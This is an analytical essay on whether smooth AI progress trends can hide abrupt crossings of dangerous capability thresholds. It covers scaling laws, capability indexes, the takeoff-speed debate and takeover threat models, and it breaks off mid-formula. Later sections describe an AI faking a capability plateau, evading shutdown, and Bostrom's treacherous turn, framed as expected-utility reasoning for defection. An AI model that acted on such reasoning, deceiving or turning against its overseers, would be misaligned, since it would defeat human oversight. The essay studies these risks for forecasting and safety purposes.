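# Whether smooth AI progress trends can hide sudden crossings of dangerous capability thresholds

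## What the smooth curves measure and what counts as a sudden crossing

A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions, write software and operate computers. Two measures of these models have followed fairly steady curves for years. Training loss, the average error of a model's predictions on text, falls as developers spend more on training. Combined benchmark indexes, which summarize each model's results on many tests as a single number, rise from year to year.

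Researchers who study the risk of an AI takeover, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, care less about averages than about particular abilities. They want to know when a model will work reliably for weeks without supervision, break into well-defended networks, or copy itself onto new machines and keep running there. The averages move steadily. Whether this means a dangerous ability will also emerge gradually, leaving time to prepare, depends on what the curves measure and what "sudden" means.

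### Training loss and scaling laws

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Training loss is the average of this loss over a very large number of tokens, measured in nats. A training loss of 1.97 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens was about 14%.

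Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and plotted their loss against the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), the amount of text, and the compute (the total arithmetic used in training). On logarithmic axes the points fell close to straight lines, which represent power laws, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. In their fit, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and the compute exponent of 0.05 implies that ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%.

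The line has to flatten eventually, since text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic scaling law with a floor:

L(X) = L∞ + k · X^(−α)

Here X is compute, data or model size, L∞ is the floor, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to their own training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a version with separate terms for model size and data to the results of more than 400 models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fit described the data poorly, partly because the optimiser behind it had stopped too early. They estimated it again from points that they read off a published chart:

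L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/T^0.366

N is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.97 nats. Doubling both parameters and tokens takes four times the compute and lowers the loss by only about 0.03 nats, to 1.94.

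Forecasts from such curves depend heavily on the form of the curve. For Pythia, a family of open models, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports that a power law without a floor underestimated the 12-billion-parameter model's loss by half a nat, an error many times larger than the gain in the Chinchilla example. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that uncertainty about the exponent makes a forecast's range of error grow with the logarithm of its distance from the pilot runs, and that changing the training method or data can move the curve itself. Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues both found smooth curves but disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's fit called for a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann's called for equal growth in both. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026)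 cites work that traces such discrepancies to the small scale of the experiments.

A larger difficulty for anyone watching for dangerous abilities is that loss averages over every kind of text. Kaplan and colleagues compared loss to economic growth, whose smooth total doesn't show which technologies are behind it, and wrote that steady improvement "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can happen. Any one task makes up a tiny part of the probability distribution over a model's outputs, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves. This argument doesn't establish how often that happens. It is consistent with the experience of forecasters, who have found performance on particular tasks harder to predict than loss, as *Neural Neural Scaling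 Laws* (2026) notes.

### How an index joins many tests

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, come closer to what people care about, but each covers a limited band of difficulty. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, for example, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 1% of a mock version of the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. GSM8K was too easy to distinguish GPT-4 well from a better model, and the mock AIME was too hard to distinguish it well from a worse one. Test designers can widen the band by mixing easy and hard questions, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that this leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

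Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined such tests into one scale. They gave every model an ability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and supposed that

score = σ(a(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A program then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest, by least squares, to the observed scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method relies on overlap. Because many models have taken both an easier and a harder benchmark, the fit can place the two on a common scale, and with them models that never took the same test. Stretching or shifting the whole scale would fit the data equally well, so the team pinned one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1.

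Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 150. The fit does not use dates, so the roughly straight line that the best models' scores follow over time is a finding rather than an assumption. Ho and colleagues estimate its slope at 0.55 raw units a year, or about 13 ECI points when converted using the two calibration models.

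A trend that is linear in ECI may not be linear in other measures. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

A single score also hides differences between models of equal overall strength. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the score into four abilities and finds that models have passed every human tier on scientific knowledge and reasoning but are still behind human experts on fluid intelligence. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite great skill in its own field. It also keeps a separate index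 for cyber abilities, and many of the benchmarks in that index are not in the general ECI.

### The success curve

The logistic formula also describes single tasks. It comes from item response theory, a branch of educational and psychological testing in which, as Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* illustrates, every question has its own curve relating ability to the chance of a correct answer. For a model that attempts one task,

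P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where P is the chance of success, C the model's ability, D the task's difficulty and a the steepness. When C equals D, the chance is 50%. It reaches 90% when a(C − D) equals the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, and it stands at 10% when a(C − D) equals −2.2. A model therefore goes from 10% to 90% over 4.4/a units of ability.

Suppose an index rises 15 points a year and a task has difficulty 160 and steepness 0.4 per point. The difficulty and steepness are invented for illustration.

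| Month | Index C | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145.00 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 148.75 | 1% |
| 6 | 152.50 | 5% |
| 9 | 156.25 | 18% |
| 12 | 160.00 | 50% |
| 15 | 163.75 | 82% |
| 18 | 167.50 | 95% |
| 21 | 171.25 | 99% |

The index gains 3.75 points every quarter, but the success rate gains less than one percentage point in the first quarter and 32 in the fourth. The success rate climbs from 10% to 90% over 11 index points, or just under nine months, although the underlying progress has not accelerated. With a steepness of 0.1, the same climb would take 44 points and nearly three years. In this model, a steady rise in the index C always produces an S-shaped rise in the success rate on any one task, but how long that rise takes depends on the steepness a, which cannot be inferred from the trend in C.

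Epoch AI's data show the same shape, with a good deal of scatter. On the mock AIME, GPT-4o scored 6% at an ECI of 129, o1-mini 45% at 135 and GPT-5 91% at 150. A benchmark pools questions of unequal difficulty, which flattens its curve, so the curve for a single question would usually be steeper. The fitted curve is an expected score across models, and any one model can score far from it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning mode, scored 22% at an ECI of 136.2, while a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model scored 51% at 136.4.

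### Steep, fast and unexpected

People might call the change in the table sudden for three largely unrelated reasons. It may be *steep*, meaning that a small increase in ability or compute produces a large increase in success. It may be *fast*, meaning that few months pass between failure and competence. Or it may be *unexpected*, meaning that the people watching had not forecast it. A forum post, *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”*, draws similar distinctions and notes that different worries depend on different ones. For instance, whether anyone has time to react depends mainly on clock time.

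A capability can improve steeply with model size but slowly over time. Ganguli and colleagues note that every GPT-3 model below 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit addition problems right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The calendar time between failure and success depends on how quickly developers move from the smaller size to the larger. If the index in the table rose by 1.5 points a year instead of 15, the same curve would take more than seven years to go from 10% to 90%.

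A fast change can be smooth. In debates about "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, writers have long used "slow" to mean continuous. Raemon objects in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that continuous progress might well take less calendar time than a late jump, because AI systems would be speeding up AI development throughout. This is a weakly held forecast, but it is enough to show that a smooth curve does not guarantee spare time.

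A model can surprise people without changing. Ganguli and colleagues cite AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, whose players discovered that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. It had been able to do this since its release. But a steep rise in performance may surprise nobody. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that, for several tasks on which earlier work had found abrupt jumps, its method could often predict where the rise would occur from models that scored only slightly above chance.

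What people expect also depends on which quantity they plot. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* relays an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know the right metric, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. This objection partly applies to the ECI, because nobody could plot the early part of its curve until the later benchmarks existed.

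"Discontinuous" is stricter than any of these terms. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* reserves it for a step in capability or in its rate of change, and calls very rapid growth along a single curve "continuous, but fast". The success curve has no such step at any value of a. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets aside the case where a quantity rises above zero for the first time. Jumps in an established curve appear to be rare, but any metric that starts at zero must rise from it once. Several abilities that matter for a takeover may start at zero, in which case there is no earlier curve from which to measure a jump.

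### Thresholds in the world and thresholds in a policy

The term "capability threshold" has two meanings. One is a threshold in the world, the level of ability at which some harm becomes feasible. This level depends on the model, but also on how quickly defenders fix weaknesses, how much computing power costs, and how many copies of the model an attacker can run. It can therefore change while the model stays the same, and nobody observes it directly.

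A policy threshold is a capability level that an AI developer defines in advance, with a commitment to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Staff use test results and judgement to decide whether a model has reached it. They decide yes or no on a particular date, so even gradual progress is recorded as a sudden crossing. A cautious developer may declare the threshold reached because tests cannot rule it out, long before the harm it is meant to prevent is feasible. If the tests are weak, that harm can become feasible while the model is still classed as safe under the policy. An announced crossing is therefore good evidence of what a model can do only to the extent that the company's tests and definitions are sound.

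### The inference in question

Let A(t) be a smooth aggregate at time t, such as training loss or the ECI. Let c(t) measure one ability, such as the chance that the best available model completes a given network attack. Let f(c) be an outcome that depends on that ability, such as the resulting damage. What can an observer infer about c(t) from A(t), and about f(c) from c(t)?

If A(t) is a plain average, how much it reveals about c(t) depends on the weight w that c has in it. A jump of size J in c moves A by wJ. An observer who cannot distinguish movements in A smaller than ε from noise can exclude only jumps in c larger than ε/w, and only if no other component fell at the same moment. For example, with 40 equally weighted tests and noise of one percentage point (both invented figures), the score on one test could jump by 40 points without visibly changing the average. If no test in the aggregate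 measures the ability, w is zero, and any inference depends on how closely that ability has moved with the ones the tests do cover. Inferring f(c) from c(t) requires separate evidence about defences, costs and numbers of copies, because these determine what a given success rate makes possible.

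## The case for gradual arrival and the case for abrupt arrival

AI researchers were arguing about both steps of this inference, from an aggregate to an ability and from an ability to its effects, years before anyone had a combined index. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), made the best-known case for gradual arrival in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage and rejected most of it. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) then spent two hours looking for a prediction to bet on. They didn't find one that night, but the attempt shows fairly precisely where they disagree.

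### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's case for gradual arrival rests on two claims, stated most briefly in *arguments about fast takeoff* (2018). A cruder version of a system is easier to build than the system itself, and "a crappier AGI would have almost as big an impact". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Competitors therefore have reason to build the cruder version first. Suppose a group can raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano reasons in *Takeoff speeds* that six months earlier, somebody would almost certainly have found it worth raising half as much for an AI that could merely transform the world, because six months of profits from it would be enormous. The same reasoning applies to each earlier system. On this argument, companies and armies will have been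 using slightly weaker AIs for a while by the time a dangerous one exists.

Christiano put this in testable form by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten, which works out to just under 3% a year. Even the takeoff he called "slow" would mean growth at nearly seven times the present rate.

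Yudkowsky accepted that precursors exist but denied that they need to have much effect. He pointed out that an hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their pile of uranium and graphite was almost good enough but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He also suggested that no company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

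These examples show that a near miss can be almost worthless, but not how often this happens when many well-funded groups are competing, which is the situation Christiano had in mind. He also counted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule. He said he had no strong view about precursors containing 90% of a technology, and his claim was about what earlier systems could do. In his view, if some AI could improve itself beyond all human control in a day, then an AI from years earlier could have done so in a month, and the earlier AI is the one to worry about.

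Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply over AI that improves AI. Christiano expected systems that are mediocre at this to come before systems that are great at it. Yudkowsky argued that this overlooked how feedback works, since a nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones but runs away if each leads to 1.001. But Christiano also imagined rapid progress, with AI doubling the speed of AI research at shorter and shorter intervals, such as 12, 6 and 3 months. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 24 months, and every doubling after the first would fall within the second year. A government that took a year to react to the first doubling would then react too late, even though progress had involved no sudden jump.

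### What people could learn from intermediate systems

In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, contrasts a true jump in capability with an increase so steep that it looks like a jump from a distance. Only the steep increase has the benefit of producing intermediate systems, such as an AI that tries to deceive people but does it badly.

If AI ability grows continuously, developers could get warning signs from weaker systems before a dangerous one arrives. Kulveit imagines developers running a fixed set of deception tests, which he calls tripwires, throughout training. A model wouldn't go from inept at deception to dangerously good at it in one training step, so they could see the results worsening and slow down or stop. They would also get more than one attempt at alignment, because they could test ideas on moderately capable systems and discard the ideas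 that fail. They could perhaps use a well-aligned system to help align a slightly stronger successor. Clumsy attempts at deception might also convince people who doubt that the danger is real.

In the comments, a reader described a case that meets Kulveit's definition but offers almost none of these benefits. A new training method takes a system from random behaviour to the level of a preschool child in 24 hours, then far beyond human ability in the next 24. Kulveit answered that the developers would still be choosing to continue past the human level, and that with sensible oversight they would stop, perhaps because a smaller AI disaster had already made them cautious. Another commenter replied that an AI with its own aims might fake a plateau near that level until it was strong enough to drop the pretence. The first commenter expected the real version to take a year or two, and thought competition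 would prevent anyone from using the time well.

The benefits Kulveit lists depend on more than continuity. Developers must test often enough to keep up with training, the tests must reveal the ability even when the model has a reason to hide it, and someone must be willing to stop. Kulveit doesn't claim that continuity brings safety, and he describes a possible world in which people align each system almost perfectly but humanity still ends up powerless, with no idea what is going on.

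### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts, a research group, used history to estimate how often progress jumps abruptly. Its researchers measure a jump by extending a quantity's earlier trend, using judgement about the shape of the curve, and calculating how many years of progress along that trend would have produced the same gain. In the ratings of chess programs, for instance, they find a jump in 2007 worth slightly over five years of progress. When they applied this work to AGI, they had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years and concluded that such jumps are rare in measures people care about. The group later examined 38 trends and found ten events that produced large and robust jumps.

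The researchers deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps, so the ten events in 38 trends can't be read as a probability. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to estimate the frequency without this bias and still got 24%. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued for a figure as low as 5% for AI. People have worked on AI for some sixty years, so they may already have made the easy discoveries, and a jump specifically near human level is less likely than a jump somewhere along the curve.

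The unit of measurement matters more than the exact rate of progress. At 15 points a year, a ten-year jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 150 points, more than seven times the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In the invented example from the last section, a gain of 11 points, or about nine months of progress, raised a model's success rate on a task from 10% to 90%. AI Impacts would not count a sudden gain of that size as a large jump. The historical record is therefore decent evidence against AI suddenly making a decade's progress, but it provides very little evidence about whether one model can lack a dangerous ability and the next one have it.

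Abilities with no earlier trend are a separate problem. AI Impacts thinks AGI is unlikely to "start high", meaning to begin at an impressive level on some measure that had been at zero. It argues that a new trait important enough to revolutionise the economy should also cause a jump in something broader that people already measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This is reasonable for abilities that people pay for. But a developer earns nothing from a model's ability to hide from its overseers or survive on stolen computers, and it is hard to name a broad economic measure that would show a jump in either.

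### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main example of abrupt arrival is the human species. He and Nate Soares restate the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and the chief anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew and improved in small steps. Yet a huge gap between the species opened quickly on an evolutionary timescale, and only humans have been to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that our ancestors crossed at least one threshold along the way. They don't claim to know what it was, but it may have been language, abstract thought, or several abilities that all had to be good enough at once.

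People who argue for abrupt arrival accept that some AI trends are smooth, such as the roughly exponential growth in AI models' time horizons that the organisation METR has measured over several years. They object that nobody knows where on such a curve a threshold lies, so nobody can tell from the curve how close it is.

Christiano thinks this is the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. In *arguments about fast takeoff*, he argues that natural selection rewarded the short-term success of individuals. It didn't shape chimpanzees to make scientific progress, even if science would eventually have served them well. The leap from chimpanzees to humans was therefore in an ability that evolution was hardly optimising for. AI developers optimise for usefulness, so the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would be far more useful than a chimpanzee, and the next step up would be correspondingly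 smaller. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* points out that this reply doesn't require humans to be better designers than evolution. Even if developers searched as blindly as natural selection does, they would still be selecting for usefulness. The commenter adds that deeper understanding, if anything, makes jumps more likely, as when a fundamental insight led to nuclear weapons.

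The point about selection does not persuade Yudkowsky. In his exchange with Christiano, he argued that evolution turned an ape into a human by adding relatively few genes, so there must be small design changes that improve ability in many fields at once. Developers might find one whatever they are optimising for. Human evolution shows that such changes are possible in brains, but it doesn't show how likely developers are to find one before less general systems have transformed the economy.

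Recent language models provide a rough check on the comparison with brain size. Yudkowsky and Soares give GPT-2 about 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 175 billion, and cite an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. If that estimate is right, parameter counts quadrupled about five times in four years. The models became far more useful, but no single quadrupling produced a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Parameters are not brain tissue, and the next quadrupling might still be the important one. Still, the record so far is some evidence that increasing size alone is not enough to produce such a gap.

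Alternatively, the human leap may have had little to do with individual brains. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success to group intelligence, through innovations such as language. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* explains how this could produce a sudden acceleration. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, while human culture passes on part of what people learn. Because learning within a lifetime is vastly faster than genetic change, a species that begins to keep what it has learned will suddenly advance much faster. Language models, which learn from human writing, start out past that threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this about language and science, but suggest that long-term memory or continuous learning might be the missing piece for AI instead.

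*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay criticising Christiano's reply, calls the arguments speculative and reports only a slight shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff. That seems about right for AI in general, but Christiano's reply leaves a lot of room for abrupt change in the abilities that matter for takeover. In *Takeoff speeds*, he says that features of a technology that nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time". Developers work hard to make models reliable over long tasks because customers will pay for it, so by his reasoning that ability should improve gradually. But they don't set out to make models good at evading shutdown. That ability would be a by-product of others, much as science was in humans, and Christiano's argument gives no reason to expect it to arrive gradually.

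### Scale, loss and surprise

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, argued for abrupt change on more general grounds in *More Is Different for AI* (2022). He took his title from an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on how large collections of simple things can behave in new ways. Uranium, for example, starts a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together. Steinhardt expected larger AI models to keep developing new kinds of behaviour, and he warned that researchers who extrapolate only from existing systems will miss them.

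Ganguli and colleagues gave examples of abrupt gains in language models, such as the steep rise in GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, though other researchers dispute how much of such rises comes from the method of scoring. They also noted that because loss falls predictably, a company can spend heavily on a larger model with some confidence that it will be better overall, even though its particular abilities are hard to predict. The smooth curve that looks reassuring from outside thus encourages developers to build models whose abilities they can't foresee.

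In 2021, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether curves of loss against model size would look distinctive when a model reached what Yudkowsky calls the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky asked in return whether such curves had jumped when researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Christiano said they had not really jumped, although he had only one good graph in mind. Yudkowsky then said that the decisive technology might show no big jump on existing tasks. It might start by doing well on tasks that few people were studying, and improve much faster on those.

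Neither man's argument, then, depended on a kink in the loss curve. Christiano saw the transformer as one more improvement, not much larger than what researchers were getting from bigger models anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares say that researchers can draw graphs on which the transformer was only a modest gain over rival designs, and yet AI became useful in a new way. If both sides are right about the graphs, an unbroken loss curve fits either view, so we can't use it to choose between them.

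### What each side expected in 2021

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's model allowed anything to happen up to the end, so it was unfair for Yudkowsky to claim credit when events surprised other people. Yudkowsky found Christiano's predictions so loosely worded that he couldn't tell what would count against them. Still, their expectations differed on several points in the exchange.

| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
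|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI | Rises from roughly $10 billion a year in research to trillions | Trillions are "pretty darn prohibited"; rapid growth mainly needs huge profits that regulators can't block |
| Codex, OpenAI's early programming model | Earns under $10 million a year at first, then doubles every year | No great surprise if it stagnates for five years, or leaps ahead within two |
| World output | Very likely grows 10% in some year before AI takes over | Probably stays on trend until the world suddenly ends |
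| The AI that takes over | A plain example of technology already earning trillions | Possibly an odd prototype, away from most of the investment |

These arguments rest on a disagreement about how thoroughly competitors search for new ideas. Both had in mind AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano explained its success by saying that a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. He thought nobody could repeat this in an industry that had already spent trillions on research and made the easy gains. Yudkowsky replied that companies were spending billions on better software at the time, yet no other medium-sized team with such hardware was trying to build anything like AlphaGo. A field can spend an enormous amount of money and still leave its most important path almost unexplored. The Wright brothers,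 for example, accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport.

### Investment and economic effect since then

Christiano's predictions about investment have done well. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies planned $725 billion in capital spending, up 77% from $410 billion the year before. These sums include buildings and equipment for running AI services, so they aren't comparable with the $10 billion that Christiano gave for AI research alone, but they are a long way towards the trillions he expected. He had also said in advance that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, which would leave no time for a competitive industry to form. Growth of 77% is steep but far below that tenfold increase.

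Revenue has also grown from year to year rather than appearing all at once. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, as Sherwood News (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. This is far more than the $320 million that Christiano's forecast for Codex would have reached after five doublings, but it covers all of OpenAI's products, not just programming. The source of the revenue partly supports Yudkowsky, who had said that if he were to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as Codex. AI companies have made much of their money from software that needs no official approval.

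Christiano later proposed a rough calculation of how much this should shift anyone's opinion. Suppose a believer in fast takeoff thinks it equally likely to begin during each tenfold increase in annual AI revenue from $10 million to $10 trillion. That range contains six such increases, and revenue of $20 billion, which OpenAI reached by itself, is 3.3 increases in, or 55% of the way. The believer would therefore have given a 45% chance to fast takeoff starting above that level. Someone who thinks a gradual takeoff was certain to pass through this level should then multiply the odds in its favour by about 2.2 (1 divided by 0.45).

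Critics objected that the fast view contains no such forecast. One of them said that the conservation of energy can't be used to predict how quickly tritium decays, and physicists don't trust it any less for that. Someone who thinks that AGI will need quite different methods can accept that language models might earn as much as the internet has. Christiano answered that anyone who expects an abrupt takeoff is also predicting that AI will not transform the world before then, and should be able to say how much revenue would change their mind. This seems fair, but the factor of 2.2 is then only as good as the range of revenues that Christiano chose for his opponents.

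Christiano's predictions about Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, have held up less well. He expected competition to push down its high prices and its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Fortune (2026), in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, reports that sales more than doubled from a year earlier. This doesn't strictly refute him, because revenue can grow while profit margins shrink, but a company that has lost its lead rarely doubles its sales. Christiano's larger argument relies on competitors closing gaps quickly. If one company can stay ahead for years in a market this valuable, an AI developer might too.

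World output has so far grown as Yudkowsky expected. AI has not pushed annual growth close to 10% in any year since 2021, and the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition has not begun. This doesn't refute Christiano, who expected such growth only as AI approached the point of takeover, and who later gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff with no four-year doubling first. But a doubling that started today would not finish until late 2030. If an AI capable of taking over the world arrives before then, it will come without the economic warning Christiano predicted, even if benchmark scores have risen smoothly.

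## The case that gradual competence can have sudden consequences

Christiano expected world output to give warning of a takeover because he thought AI's effects would grow along with its abilities. On a third view, abilities may grow just as gradually as he said and their effects may still arrive all at once. In the notation of the first section, c(t) is smooth but f(c) has a step in it. A forum post, *takes on takeoff*, counts this among the claims that are probably true and hardly worth disputing. Continuous changes in compute, investment or loss can cause jumps in something further downstream, such as accuracy on a task or "number of worlds paperclipped". (The joke refers to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible.)

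A slightly better tool usually makes work go only slightly better, so the claim that gradual competence can have sudden consequences needs a mechanism. Three possible mechanisms are contests, plans with several essential parts, and an AI's own choice between obeying and rebelling.

### Contests between nearly equal sides

A worker who is 2% better than a colleague may produce 2% more, but an army that is 2% better may win the whole war. Suppose two sides start with 50 units of resources each, and the winner of every encounter takes one unit from the loser until one side has nothing left. Mathematicians call this the gambler's ruin problem. If the first side wins each encounter with probability p, its chance of ending up with everything is

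P = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^50)

| Chance of winning one encounter | Chance of taking everything |
|---|---|
| 48% | 2% |
| 49% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 88% |
| 52% | 98% |

A gain of four percentage points turns near-certain defeat into near-certain victory, though the contest may not end quickly. At 52%, it lasts about 1,200 encounters on average, which takes 50 days at one encounter an hour and a century at one a month.

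Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, makes a similar point from history in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argues that a conqueror doesn't need a godlike advantage, because it can start small and scale up. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly attributes human dominance over other animals to a slightly larger set of mental abilities. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes on his book, cites an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also distinguish capability, which belongs to the AI system, from power, which also depends on what people allow the system to do.

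The table also leaves out defenders' efforts to keep up. In the first section's example, ability rose by 15 points a year while difficulty stayed fixed, and the success rate went from 10% to 90% in just under nine months. If defenders use AI to make an attack harder by 12 points a year, the attacker gains on them by only 3 points a year, and the same increase takes more than three and a half years. If defenders make the attack harder by the full 15 points a year, the attacker's success rate doesn't rise at all.

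Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will often favour defenders, who can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before anyone attacks. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software for flaws. The argument is a good one when organisations install fixes quickly, but a hospital running ten-year-old software benefits little, and attackers can choose to target it instead.

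EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* uses equations to track a cooperative and an uncooperative pool of AI systems. It assigns rates to processes such as how well each pool propagates itself and how quickly people detect and correct misbehaviour. The researchers ran the model many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain rates. In some runs the uncooperative share stayed low permanently, and in others it curved upwards. EleutherAI considers both outcomes possible. Smooth changes in the rates can therefore have a large effect if they shift the system from one outcome to the other, just as a self-copying program spreads or dies out depending on whether each copy starts more than one new copy on average.

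### Plans that need every part

Suppose stealing control of a company's computers takes four abilities: finding a weakness, getting in, moving around unnoticed and keeping access after someone starts looking. If the four succeed or fail independently, the plan's chance of success is the product of their chances. When three of them work 95% of the time and one works 5% of the time, the plan succeeds 4% of the time. If only the weak ability improves, to 95%, the plan succeeds 81% of the time. As with the 40 tests in the first section, a plain average would barely change.

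A plan that requires several abilities can't become feasible faster than the last of them improves, and that improvement may be gradual. But the other abilities may have been nearly perfect for years with little visible effect, so the last improvement can have an effect out of proportion to its size. Someone who judges the danger by past damage will underestimate it.

Most real plans have substitutes for a missing part. An AI that can't handle laboratory equipment might pay people who can, and one that is poor at writing malicious software might buy some. A substitute lets a cruder, more expensive version of the plan go ahead sooner, which restores the intermediate cases that Christiano expects. The step is sharpest when money and human helpers can't supply the missing part.

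The same reasoning can lead to the opposite conclusion. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the weakest sector will hold back long-term economic growth, however good AI becomes at everything else. If the industrial revolution had needed only steam power, they write, "the Roman Empire would have done it". Their main example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors and generators barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines, reorganise the work, and change how they hired and trained people. They learned how by experiment, industry by industry, so electrification took effect gradually.

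How suddenly the effects appear therefore depends on which missing part arrives last. A developer may supply an AI ability to every copy of a model in one release, whereas a redesigned factory or a new law will arrive at different times in different places and spread the effects out. For a network attack, the last part could plausibly be an AI ability. To do without people altogether, an AI would also need machines to run power stations and make chips, which a software update can't supply.

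### The treacherous turn

An AI's own decision could also cause a sudden change. In a story from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at innocent people, but accidents become rarer as the software improves, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a promising general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect. Its behavior improves as its intelligence grows, so they let it out, and it turns against them.

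Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". A weak AI with aims of its own cooperates because it would lose a fight, and it gets better at cooperating as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough to win, it no longer has that reason to cooperate.

Bostrom's account contains no formula, but expected-utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, supplies one. Let V_win be the value that the AI places on a successful takeover, V_fail the value it places on a failed attempt, and V_comply the value it places on continuing to obey. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth pV_win + (1 − p)V_fail on average. This is more than V_comply when

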